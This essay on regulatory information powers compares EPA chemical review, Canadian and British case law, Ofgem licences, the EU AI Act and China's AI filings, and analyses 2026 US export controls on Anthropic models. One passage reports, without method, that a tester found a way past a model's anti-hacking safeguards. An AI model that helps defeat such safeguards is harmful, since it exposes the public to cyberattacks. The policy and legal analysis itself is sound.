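GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2005) reports the EPA's estimate that most notices contained no test data of any kind, and only about 15 percent had health or safety data. Tests could take more than a year and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Act gave companies little reason to pay for them, and arguably a reason not to, since they would have to hand over any bad results.

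The EPA filled the gap mostly with computer models, which predicted a chemical's effects from those of structurally similar chemicals. The models were useful for picking out chemicals that needed a closer look, but their accuracy varied. In one industry study, they predicted toxicity to trout very well but got the effect on algae wrong about a quarter of the time.

When the models' results raised concern, the EPA could restrict production until it received real data, though it could not directly order tests as part of this review. It could impose the restriction if it had too little information and the chemical either might be dangerous or would reach many people or the environment in large amounts. Companies often accepted such restrictions in a *consent order*, a binding agreement with the agency. A typical order might require protection for workers, or toxicity tests once production reached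 a certain volume, when the company would presumably have some sales to pay for them.

The EPA issued orders on more than 1,200 of the 32,000 new chemicals that companies had submitted by 2005 (just under 4 percent). For about 570, it required companies to notify it again before putting the chemical to a significant new use. Companies withdrew their notices for more than 1,600 others, sometimes after the EPA said it planned to require tests or restrict the chemical. EPA officials explained that companies often withdrew when they doubted that sales would cover the cost of testing. The withdrawals kept some dangerous chemicals off the market, and probably some harmless ones too, but the EPA learned nothing more about any of them.

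The EPA had no such leverage over the 62,000 chemicals already on sale in 1979, because their makers did not need its permission. It could require tests by rule only after finding that a chemical might pose an unreasonable risk, or that companies made a lot of it and exposure was substantial. This made it hard for the EPA to demand evidence of a risk without already having some. By 2005 it had required tests on fewer than 200 of these chemicals.

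The EPA tried to avoid rulemaking by negotiating voluntary testing agreements. In 1984 a federal court in New York held that the agency could not substitute these for the procedure Congress had set out, at least for chemicals that a government committee had singled out for testing. The EPA then created a more formal kind of agreement, which covered about 60 chemicals by 2005. The agency's lawyers thought these agreements would hold up in court but conceded that this was "not free from doubt".

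In 2016 Congress rewrote much of the Act:

| Question | Under the 1976 Act | Since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Must a company test a new chemical before notifying the EPA? | No | No |
| What if the EPA has too little information? | It may restrict the chemical | It must restrict the chemical |
| What if the EPA misses its deadline? | The company may start production | The company must wait, but gets its fee back |
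| How can the EPA require tests? | By rule, after finding possible risk or substantial exposure | Also by order, without that finding, if it explains why it needs the data |

The change to the deadline made a notice much more like an approval, because a company now needs a decision from the EPA before it can start. The EPA can also order tests on a new chemical while reviewing it, and on an existing one when assessing its risks. But Congress still did not require a basic set of tests for every new chemical, so a company can submit a notice with no data and the EPA has to decide what to ask for. GAO's counts date from 2005 and cover only the old system. A fair comparison would need the same counts for later years and would have to account for the new fees and extra work that Congress gave the EPA at the same time.

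### Signs that an approval is failing to produce information

A growing number of undated promises in an agency's files is a warning sign, usually that the agency lost its leverage at approval and didn't replace it. An agency can write deadlines and consequences into the approval, and it can also withhold part of the approval. If its statute allows, the Coastal Office could let Calder Fish install ten pens now and forty more after the company reports on its first season.

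Another bad sign is that an agency knows much more about newcomers than about established companies. In 1998 the EPA looked for six basic kinds of safety data on 2,863 chemicals that companies made or imported in very large amounts. All six were publicly available for only 7 percent of the chemicals, and none for 43 percent. The EPA then asked companies to volunteer the data. They agreed for most of the chemicals, but in 2005 GAO found more than 300 that no company had agreed to cover. Asking applicants tougher questions does nothing to close this gap, and it may encourage customers to stay with older, less studied products. Closing the gap usually takes legislation, as it did when Congress required some foreign buyers to file with CFIUS.

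Sometimes applicants answer every question truthfully and the agency still learns little, because nobody has done the relevant study. The agency then needs the power to order the study or to withhold approval until it is done. Some applicants will withdraw rather than pay for the study, so the agency should count withdrawn applications as well as completed studies. If many applicants withdraw as soon as the agency asks for data, it may be asking for too much too early. It might get more data by requiring a smaller test first and a larger one after sales begin.

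Companies can stop believing an agency's threats, and this is the hardest problem to see from inside the agency. By 2009, as GAO told Congress, the EPA had restricted only five existing chemicals since 1976, and a court had thrown out its rule phasing out most uses of asbestos. The threat of a ban therefore gave makers of older chemicals little reason to volunteer bad news. In 2006 the HHS Office of Inspector General suggested that the FDA seek smaller penalties such as fines, because it could withdraw a drug only in limited circumstances. An agency can check whether companies are likely to believe the threat it relies on by asking when it last carried it out. If the Coastal Office has never closed a pen over a missing report, Calder probably doesn't expect it to.

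## The same question in Canada, Britain, the European Union and China

American regulators have often had to wait for Congress to give them powers that they could not get from their approvals. An Alberta regulator thought its legislature had already given it enough power through a clause that let it attach any conditions it considered necessary, but the Supreme Court of Canada ruled against it by one vote.

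### Canada: a conditions clause that added very little

ATCO, a gas company, wanted to sell land and buildings in Calgary that it no longer used to supply gas. It needed approval from the Alberta Energy and Utilities Board, which also set its prices. The board found the sale would not harm customers and approved it, but ordered ATCO to give customers two thirds of the profit. A statute let the board impose "any additional conditions that the Board considers necessary in the public interest". The board also argued, as American agencies do, that its power to refuse the sale included a lesser power to allow it with conditions.

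In *ATCO Gas and Pipelines Ltd. v. Alberta (Energy and Utilities Board)* (2006), the Supreme Court of Canada rejected the condition by four votes to three. Justice Michel Bastarache wrote for the majority that it would be absurd to let the board attach any condition it wished to any order. He read the clause in light of the board's main work, setting fair prices and protecting the gas supply. The board could refuse a sale that threatened the service, or make the company reinvest some of the proceeds in its system, so it did not need to give the profit to customers.

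Canadian courts call an implied power a power by *necessary implication*. Bastarache required evidence that the board needed the power, as a practical matter, to achieve what the legislature wanted. He also cited a list from a 1987 decision by Ontario's energy regulator, under which a court may imply a power if:

1. the regulator needs it to carry out its mandate and achieve the statute's aims;
2. the statute does not expressly grant it;
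3. the mandate is broad enough to suggest that the legislature meant to grant it;
4. the regulator has not already dealt with the matter through its express powers; and
5. the legislature has not considered granting the power and decided against it.

If the Coastal Office were Canadian, it could make a good case under this list for seeing Calder Fish's disease records. That case would fail if Parliament had debated and rejected an inspection power for the office. *ATCO* is also a weaker precedent against requiring reports than against taking money, because Bastarache relied heavily on the rule that courts should not read a vague statute as taking away property. A company that files a report keeps its land and profits.

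Justice Ian Binnie, dissenting with two colleagues, saw no need to imply a power, because the legislature had expressly let the board impose the conditions it considered necessary. The board had reasoned that ATCO would have no incentive to look for property it could do without if customers got the whole profit, and might start speculating in land if it kept all the profit itself. Binnie accepted that the board had to act in good faith and for the statute's purposes, but did not think the risk of abuse justified narrowing the power.

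The dissent has the better argument on the wording of the clause. The majority's reading is closer to the Fifth Circuit's view of "public interest" in the Form 395-B case. Woolley, in *"Practical Necessity" or "Highly Sophisticated Opportunism"?*, concludes that the majority left the board with essentially no more than the implied power any regulator has. Daly, in *Against ATCO*, criticises Bastarache for tracing implied powers to the common law, when they must come from statute.

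Calgary, which represented the customers, argued that ATCO had conceded the board's power by asking it to approve a plan for the profits. Bastarache replied that such an admission could not change the law. A Canadian regulator therefore probably doesn't gain the power to require disclosure because a company offers it in an application.

Lawyers have since used *ATCO* in disputes about data. In 2018 a gas utility in British Columbia asked its regulator to exclude employee information from an earlier order about the company's data. *FortisBC Energy Inc.'s Submission on Jurisdiction* (Ghikas, 2018) included *ATCO* among its authorities.

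The majority decided for itself how far the board's powers went. In *Vavilov* (2019), the Supreme Court of Canada largely abandoned that approach. Courts now presume that they should ask only whether a regulator's view of its own powers was reasonable. But if a statute provides an appeal to the courts on questions of law, judges still decide those questions for themselves. Alberta's statute provided one, so the board in *ATCO* would probably get no more deference today.

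### Britain: conditions imposed and obligations agreed

English planning law has a similar clause, which lets a local council grant planning permission "subject to such conditions as they think fit". In *Newbury District Council v Secretary of State for the Environment* (1981), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that a condition must serve a planning purpose, relate fairly and reasonably to the permitted development, and not be so unreasonable that no reasonable council could have imposed it.

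The UK Supreme Court's *DB Symmetry Ltd and another v Swindon Borough Council* (2022) shows how a condition can fail even when it has an obvious planning purpose. Swindon had permitted a business park within a planned group of new villages with about 8,000 homes. Condition 39 required the developer to build access roads so that each unit had a "fully functional highway". The council claimed that this obliged the developer to open the roads to the public, which would have helped connect the villages.

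Lord Hodge, for a unanimous court, held that a council could not use a planning condition to get a public road across private land. Parliament had given councils two other ways to do this: negotiate an agreement with the owner, or buy the land compulsorily and pay for it. A condition would let the council avoid paying. The D.C. Circuit had reasoned similarly in *Panhandle*, when FERC used a certificate to avoid the Natural Gas Act's procedure for cutting prices. Lord Hodge upheld condition 39 by reading it as a rule about how to build the roads.

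An applicant can also lose its permission if a condition is unlawful. In *Hall v Shoreham*, the 1964 case on which Lord Hodge relied, a company successfully challenged a condition requiring it to build a road and let its neighbours' traffic use it. But the Court of Appeal held that the condition was so fundamental that the whole permission was void. The American railroad in the 1931 case, by contrast, kept its approval. An English developer that objects to a reporting condition should therefore check whether the council would have granted permission without it.

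The council could have asked for the same roads in a *planning obligation*, a binding promise that a landowner usually makes by agreement. A planning obligation must have a planning purpose and not be wholly unreasonable, but it need not relate to the development. Lord Hodge acknowledged that the developer might seem to have no real choice, since the council can refuse permission if the developer won't agree. He answered that the developer can be bound only by its own voluntary act and may have room to negotiate.

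That answer would not reassure a developer with no other site, but regulations passed in 2010 give developers more practical protection. A council may count an obligation as a reason for granting permission only if it is necessary to make the development acceptable, directly related to the development, and fairly related to it in scale and kind. The courts also review offers that developers make voluntarily. In 2019 the Supreme Court quashed permission for a wind turbine because the developer's offer to share its turnover with the community had no planning purpose.

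Under these rules, a council could probably require a wind farm's owner to report noise levels, because it needs the readings to protect the neighbours. It could not demand the owner's group accounts out of curiosity, because that is not a planning purpose, and having the owner sign an agreement would not change that.

### An information power inside a British licence

Electricity suppliers in Britain need a licence from Ofgem, the energy regulator. Section 7 of the Electricity Act 1989 allows licence conditions that seem "requisite or expedient" given the regulator's statutory duties, "whether or not relating to the activities authorised by the licence". A condition must therefore relate to Ofgem's duties but need not relate to selling electricity, which removes the objection that defeats many American conditions.

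The Act also makes a set of *standard conditions* part of every supply licence. Under standard condition 5, a supplier must give Ofgem any information the regulator reasonably requires, or considers may be necessary, for its functions. A supplier that breaks a licence condition risks a fine of up to 10 percent of its turnover. Ofgem therefore has an enforceable information power, though Parliament left its wording to the licence.

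Because the power is in the licence, Ofgem can widen it. Until 2017, condition 5 did not cover information that Ofgem wanted for its general monitoring of the market. Ofgem was replacing detailed rules with broad principles, such as treating customers fairly, and wanted to see how suppliers applied them. Ofgem's *Modification pursuant to Section 11A of the Electricity Act 1989* (2017) removed this exception but kept another, for information that a court could not make the supplier produce in a civil case, such as confidential legal advice.

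The change took less than four months. Ofgem published its proposal on 22 June, considered 15 responses, and announced on 14 August that it would go ahead after correcting two typing errors. The new condition applied from 10 October. The government could have vetoed it, and suppliers could have asked permission to appeal to the Competition and Markets Authority. Ofgem changed the licence under a power that Parliament had expressly given it, whereas some American agencies rely on past practice.

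### The European Union: information powers without a licence

The EU's AI Act took the opposite course for general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. It requires developers to prepare technical documentation and lets the European Commission demand it, but developers don't need a licence to put a model on the market.

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the Commission may ask a developer for that documentation and any additional information it needs to assess the developer's compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for a wrong or incomplete answer. Official curiosity, which was enough in *Morton Salt*, would not be enough here. The Commission's AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. A company that wants to stay on good terms with the Office may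 disclose a good deal at that stage, before there is a formal request to challenge.

Article 92 lets the AI Office test a model itself. It can do so if the documents were not enough to assess compliance, or if it is investigating a systemic risk (roughly, a large-scale danger from the most capable models), according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through an API (which lets other software use the model) or other technical means, including source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*.

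The Act doesn't name model weights in that list. MLex's *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* reports that draft procedural rules would let the Commission inspect weights and the computers that host the model. A developer might object that the rules go further than the Act. The Commission would answer that inspecting weights is one of the "other technical means". That seems reasonable, but it leaves room for a lawsuit that a clearer Act would have avoided.

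Article 101 sets the maximum fine at 3 percent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million for ignoring a request or refusing access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* calls the information request the foundation for the Act's other enforcement powers. The strongest of these, in Article 93, lets the Commission restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. This gives the Commission some of the leverage of a licensing agency, but only after a model is launched.

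Developers' duties began on 2 August 2025. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, which is also the date in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 91*. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems, left Article 91 unchanged. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. By early December 2026 the Commission had apparently not fined anyone under Article 101. Article 91 doesn't require it to publish its requests, so outsiders can't easily tell how many it has made.

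### China: a filing that works like a licence

China's Interim Measures for generative AI took effect in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they don't apply to a company that uses a model only for its own research. Article 17 requires services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for "social mobilisation" to undergo a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

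The general rules on algorithm filing require the provider's name, the type of service and algorithm, a self-assessment report and a description for the public. Officials expect much more for a generative AI service. A company typically submits its security assessment, user agreement, rules for labelling training data, list of blocked keywords and test questions. It also gives officials access to the service so they can try their own questions.

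A technical document from February 2024 set out what the assessment should contain. It listed 31 risks, from subversion of state power to infringement of trade secrets, and called for at least 10,000 blocked keywords and 2,000 test questions. A national standard replaced it in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but a company that ignored it would have trouble showing that its assessment was adequate.

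By the end of March 2025 the CAC had counted 346 filed services, up from 302 three months earlier, and the total has kept growing. The count leaves out many applications built on a model someone else has already filed, which can go through a simpler local registration. It also leaves out companies that gave up or are still waiting, so it doesn't show how often officials reject a filing.

The written rules give officials wide discretion. The Interim Measures don't define "public opinion attributes", and officials can read the phrase to cover almost any public chatbot. Article 17 doesn't explicitly require filing before launch, and the general rules on algorithms let a provider file within ten working days after its service starts, but in practice companies wait for clearance. Chinese law also bars ministries from creating licences through their own rules, which may be why the Measures use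 the term "filing". For a company that can't safely launch without one, a filing has much the same effect as a licence.

The CAC can also get information outside the filing, because Article 19 of the Measures requires providers to cooperate with inspections and explain the source, scale and type of their training data, how they labelled it and how their algorithms work. China therefore combines an express information power like the EU's with a check before launch, which the EU decided not to have.

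### Differences of law and differences of drafting

These systems differ largely because their legislatures wrote particular statutes differently. Congress could copy section 7 of the Electricity Act or Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act, although American limits on searches and compelled speech would still apply to particular demands. Some American states have already passed AI laws with reporting duties. Bastarache noted that Alberta's legislature was free to give customers the profits expressly, which was the result the board wanted. Even the English rule that a developer may agree to more than a council can impose depends on a section of the planning statute, so a British regulator without such a section may not be able to obtain by agreement what it can't impose.

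Canadian and British law protect property differently from American law. *ATCO* and *DB Symmetry* both rest on a presumption that a legislature doesn't mean to take property without paying, which clear enough words can overcome. In the United States, clear words would give the agency authority, but the government might still owe compensation, as it could for the data Monsanto submitted from 1972 to 1978.

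Courts also differ in how much weight they give a regulator's view of its own powers. American judges stopped deferring to that view in *Loper Bright*, five years after Canadian judges began to presume that they should defer. An agency claiming an implied power is therefore now more likely to succeed in Canada, unless its statute gives companies an appeal on questions of law.

China's difference is the hardest to remove by redrafting the law. Redrafting Article 17 could clarify when companies must file and which services it covers. But a company that needs the CAC's goodwill for its next model has little reason to sue over an unwritten demand, and little prospect of winning if it does. Calder also has little reason to sue, but it can at least expect an American court to make the Coastal Office name the law behind its request.

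## Export licensing and government access to frontier AI models in 2026

As of early December 2026, no federal statute requires an AI developer to get permission before releasing a model or to let the government test it first. In June, however, the Commerce Department imposed export controls that took two of the most capable models off the market for more than two weeks. It withdrew the controls after the developer promised to cooperate.

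### From compulsory reports to voluntary tests

On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden ordered the Commerce Department to make companies report on the most powerful AI models they were training or planning to train. The reports had to cover safety test results and measures to protect the models' weights from theft. The requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was probably more than any developer had yet used.

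Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, a statute mainly about military supplies. Section 705 lets the President require reports, inspect records and issue subpoenas, with criminal penalties for refusing. This was an ordinary information power that did not depend on any approval. Critics doubted that the Act covered commercial AI, but no court settled the question.

In September 2024 Commerce proposed to collect the reports every quarter. It had not finalized that rule when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. The revocation ended the reporting duty but did not change section 705, so another president could use it again as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act.

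The government also got access by agreement. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a small Commerce Department office test their major models before and after release. The Trump administration kept the office and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026, Commerce announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards. CAISI cannot issue subpoenas and grants no approvals that it could withhold, so it depends on developers' goodwill or on pressure from elsewhere in the government.

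### An order that disclaimed licensing

On May 21, Trump called off a ceremony to sign an order on testing AI models about three hours before it was due to start. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, report that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Sacks reportedly passed on an industry worry that voluntary review could become de facto licensing. The draft order had a 90-day window for reviewing models before release.

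Trump signed a revised version on June 2 as Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners", whom officials help to choose. The release to partners may come well before a public launch.

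The order provides for "appropriate" protection of confidentiality and intellectual property, but it expressly creates no enforceable rights. Monsanto, by contrast, had a property claim for some of its data because a statute had guaranteed secrecy. A signed agreement with the agency that receives the model would therefore be safer for a developer than relying on the order's wording alone.

Section 3(c) adds that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. An agency therefore can't cite the section as its authority for a licence, but it can still use another law, since Section 5 preserves whatever authority agencies already have. When Commerce imposed a licence requirement under export law ten days later, it went against the spirit of the disclaimer but did not breach its terms.

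### Three letters to Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Claude Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to prevent its use for hacking, on June 9. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that a person close to the company told Reuters the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release. No law had required that approval, and it turned out to give Anthropic no protection.

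On June 12 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an *is-informed letter*, a notice that a particular company needs a licence for a specified export. Anthropic had to apply for a licence before giving any foreign national access to two of its models, and risked criminal and civil penalties if it did not, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The requirement covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

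Commerce had often used is-informed letters to control sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) explains that these letters are private, usually concern particular customers, and often come before a public rule. No earlier letter had reached so many people at once.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the two sides' conflicting accounts of what led to the letter. According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government (reportedly Amazon) found a way past Fable's safeguards that could make the model a working cyber weapon. Sacks said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic says the tester found a narrow method that exposed a few minor flaws, which the government already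 knew about and other public models could also find.

After two weeks of almost daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter on June 26. It let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time. The restrictions on Fable 5 stayed in place. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the letter, which records Anthropic's commitment to cooperate with officials on "protocols and standards and releases".

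On June 30, Commerce Secretary Lutnick withdrew the export controls on Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. He cited his department's evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026). Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that a letter seen by Reuters also lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity to the government. Lutnick added that Commerce could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

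### OpenAI's preview and a framework nobody could photograph

On the day of the second letter, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 model only to a small group of partners. The company said it had shown the model to the government and told officials who the partners were. It said the government had asked for the limited release, describing a request rather than an order, and called the release a "short-term step". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that OpenAI had been planning an open launch. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration gave the "green light" for a broad launch on July 8.

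In early August the White House finished the voluntary framework called for in the June order, but kept it secret. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on August 4. Public information about its contents comes mostly from unnamed people who attended or heard about the meetings. According to Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers only closed models, whose weights the developer does not release. During the 30-day review, the models would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them. Officials encouraged companies to share versions close to the ones they planned to release.

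People at the meeting could not scan or photograph the document, so companies were working largely from memory, according to Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026). Sources told Axios in September that they still didn't know who in government would review the models, or exactly which models the framework covered. One source summed up the definition of covered models as "you know what I mean". The White House had not published the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

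A developer in this position has more reason than Calder Fish to ask for each request in writing, because it can't check what an official says by phone against a document it wasn't allowed to keep. If officials send all the leading developers the same questions, the Paperwork Reduction Act might also require clearance, even if the survey is voluntary and covers fewer than ten companies. But the Act exempts intelligence activities, and some of the questions may be exempt because the National Security Agency takes part in the tests.

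### What Anthropic promised

The June letters, as journalists have quoted and described them, don't amount to a trade of models for market access, though many accounts treat them as one.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Anthropic needed a licence before foreign nationals could use the models | The June 12 letter |
| Anthropic agreed to report malicious activity | The June 30 letter, as Reuters described it |
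| Anthropic must give the government future models before release | An inference from its promises to cooperate on "releases" and future models |
| Commerce withdrew the controls because of the promises | Partly the June 30 letter, but Lutnick also cited a new evaluation of the risk |
| OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 because it feared a similar letter | An inference from the timing |

Anthropic's promise to report malicious activity comes closest to a continuing duty to disclose. Public accounts of the promise mention no deadline and don't define what the company must report. Drug companies made many similar promises to the FDA before 2007, and the agency often couldn't tell whether the companies had kept them.

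An express duty to hand over models might also have added less than it seems. Anthropic had agreed to government tests in 2024, and according to Anthropic's side, officials had tested Fable 5 before the launch. They apparently either missed the weakness that the outside tester reported or thought it unimportant. The dispute was more about what Anthropic had to do once somebody found a problem than about getting access.

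### Whether using a hosted model is an "export"

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations, which cover sending a controlled item out of the United States. The regulations also cover *deemed exports*, in which someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Most people use Fable over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

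Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model's technology. BIS explained when it revised its rules in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, because the technology has not been revealed. The rules also exclude object code from deemed exports, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS issued opinions that using software remotely isn't an export if no technology or source code changes hands, and those opinions were still on its website in June 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The House passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which also suggests that Congress thought the existing statute didn't cover it.

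Commerce could answer that using a model reveals more about it than using ordinary software does. In *distillation*, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and uses the answers to train another model. The Harvard essay replies that the rules don't control object code merely because somebody might reverse engineer it. A court might take distillation more seriously than the possibility of reverse engineering, since Anthropic has often warned that Chinese companies are already doing it. But distillation would be a better reason to restrict bulk use than to cut off a single programmer in Canada.

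Rozenshtein offers Commerce another argument. The regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some hacking tools. If Fable wrote a working attack for a user abroad, the answer might be a controlled export. This argument avoids the problem of release, because the user plainly receives the answer. But it doesn't fit the June 12 letter very well, because Lutnick controlled the models, not particular answers, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking. To justify a complete ban, Commerce would have to show that Fable's safeguards were too weak to stop dangerous answers.

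Model weights are the easiest part of a model to control, since anyone who copies them has the technology. But only some of Anthropic's employees could handle the weights, so a control limited to weights would not have affected customers. The letter was therefore easiest to justify as applied to Anthropic's foreign engineers, who were among the first people Lutnick exempted. Rozenshtein points out that they may also have been the people Anthropic needed to fix the problem.

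Anthropic might have tried to use the exception for published software, which the Harvard essay calls a plausible way out. But the exception looks like a poor fit because, unlike with free software, the public could use Fable without ever having a copy to pass on.

### The two provisions in the letter

One of the provisions Lutnick cited, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security, for example by telling a person that they need a licence, which is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used the power before.

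The section, however, covers only technology that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed that process (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Commerce could cite its 2018 request for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but that request asked about the entire field and did not identify Mythos 5 as a technology that needs controls.

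Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, defended the procedure at a House hearing in July. He testified that is-informed letters don't necessarily go through the interagency process that licence applications do, according to S&P Global (2026). This reasonably describes how the letters normally work, and they are meant to be fast. But it leaves open whether anyone had identified the technology before Commerce used a power that requires Commerce to identify it first.

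Lutnick also relied on section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which lets BIS require a licence for specific exports if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for this concern, but it found no precedent for using the provision to require a licence for every foreign person in the world.

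The best defence of that breadth is that a ban limited to a few countries might have stopped very little, because a Chinese intelligence officer could easily pose as a customer in Canada or Ohio. But the same reasoning would let Commerce control almost any online product that a spy might find useful, and a court would probably want clearer wording from Congress before accepting it.

### Commerce could already have asked

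Unlike the Coastal Office, Commerce has an express information power. Under the 2018 Act, it can require and inspect records and other information from anyone subject to the export rules, and it can issue subpoenas. If Commerce wanted Anthropic's reports on how Fable's safeguards had failed, it had a fairly good way to demand them without taking anything off the market.

That power may even have a stronger legal basis than the licence requirement, because courts generally let an agency investigate whether its statute applies before anyone has proved that it does. Commerce could therefore have asked who was using Fable abroad, and how, even if a court later held that remote use wasn't an export.

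A subpoena is less useful for obtaining the model itself. The Act refers to books, records and information, and those words would have to be read very broadly to cover a working copy of Mythos 5 or weeks of unrestricted access for government testers. An official who wants to run new tests needs the developer's agreement, a clearer statute, or leverage over the developer.

Commerce could have used that leverage to set conditions in a formal licence. It often attaches reporting conditions to export licences, and a condition that let CAISI test new versions would bear directly on the risk of diversion. Such a condition would have a good chance of passing the four-part test for disclosure conditions if access really were an export. Lutnick instead withdrew the licence requirement, which left Commerce to rely on Anthropic's promises and the threat of another letter.

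In 2024 the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, published *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a survey of powers that the executive branch could use without new legislation, including the Defense Production Act and export controls. The survey is still useful as a list, but it no longer describes the current position accurately. Biden's reporting duty no longer exists. Commerce added some model weights to the list of controlled items in January 2025, then announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. It formally removed the weights from the list only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). When Commerce finally used export law against a frontier model, it relied on a private letter about access, not the published control on weights.

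### Why the letter was hard to challenge

Most of the arguments a company can make against an agency's demand come from the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). However, section 4821 of title 50 exempts the government's work under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 from the APA's rules on rulemaking, licensing and court review. A company therefore can't use section 555(c) of the APA to resist an unauthorised demand, section 558 to challenge an unauthorised sanction, or section 706 to have a court set aside an arbitrary decision or compel a delayed one.

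The company can still argue that the agency violated the Constitution or went entirely beyond its powers. The second argument rarely works, and in 2025 the Supreme Court compared it to a "Hail Mary pass". In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a clothing manufacturer challenged Commerce's decision to restrict exports to it over alleged forced labour. The D.C. Circuit held that, without APA review, the manufacturer had to show that Commerce had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

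This matters a great deal to the argument about exports, because the Court relied on section 706 in *Loper Bright* when it told judges to find the best reading of a statute for themselves. If section 706 doesn't apply, a judge might conclude that Commerce had probably misread "export" and still let the letter stand because the mistake wasn't obvious enough. Skipping a process that the statute spells out would be closer to the kind of violation a court can correct.

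Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, had built its product on Fable 5, and its programmers in Canada lost access on June 12. It sued in federal court in Washington on June 23 to have the directive set aside, according to CNA's *Legal tech firm sues US over order limiting foreign access*. Legion argued that the government had exceeded its authority under the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that Fable's output was "informational material", which a separate sanctions law protects. Anthropic did not join the case, although it was suing the government over another matter at the time.

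Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. So no court decided whether using a hosted model is an export. Legion might have been able to continue, since judges don't always dismiss a case when the government stops the conduct being challenged, and Lutnick had reserved the right to resume it. But a small company has little reason to pay for that argument once its access is restored.

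### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single one did. He says the government now decides what standards the models must meet, who gets them early and when everyone else does. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute also called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" and expected it to be more arbitrary than anything under Biden, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*.

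The best evidence for this view is an answer Kessler gave at the July hearing. Representative Ami Bera asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward "voluntarily". Kessler replied that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies now knew it could use them on anyone who did not follow the process in the June order. The order contains no such threat. Kessler had connected a voluntary review to a power that Congress granted for controlling exports. This is close to what Noah meant by arm-twisting, though Wu's defence of informal pressure in fast-changing industries also applies here.

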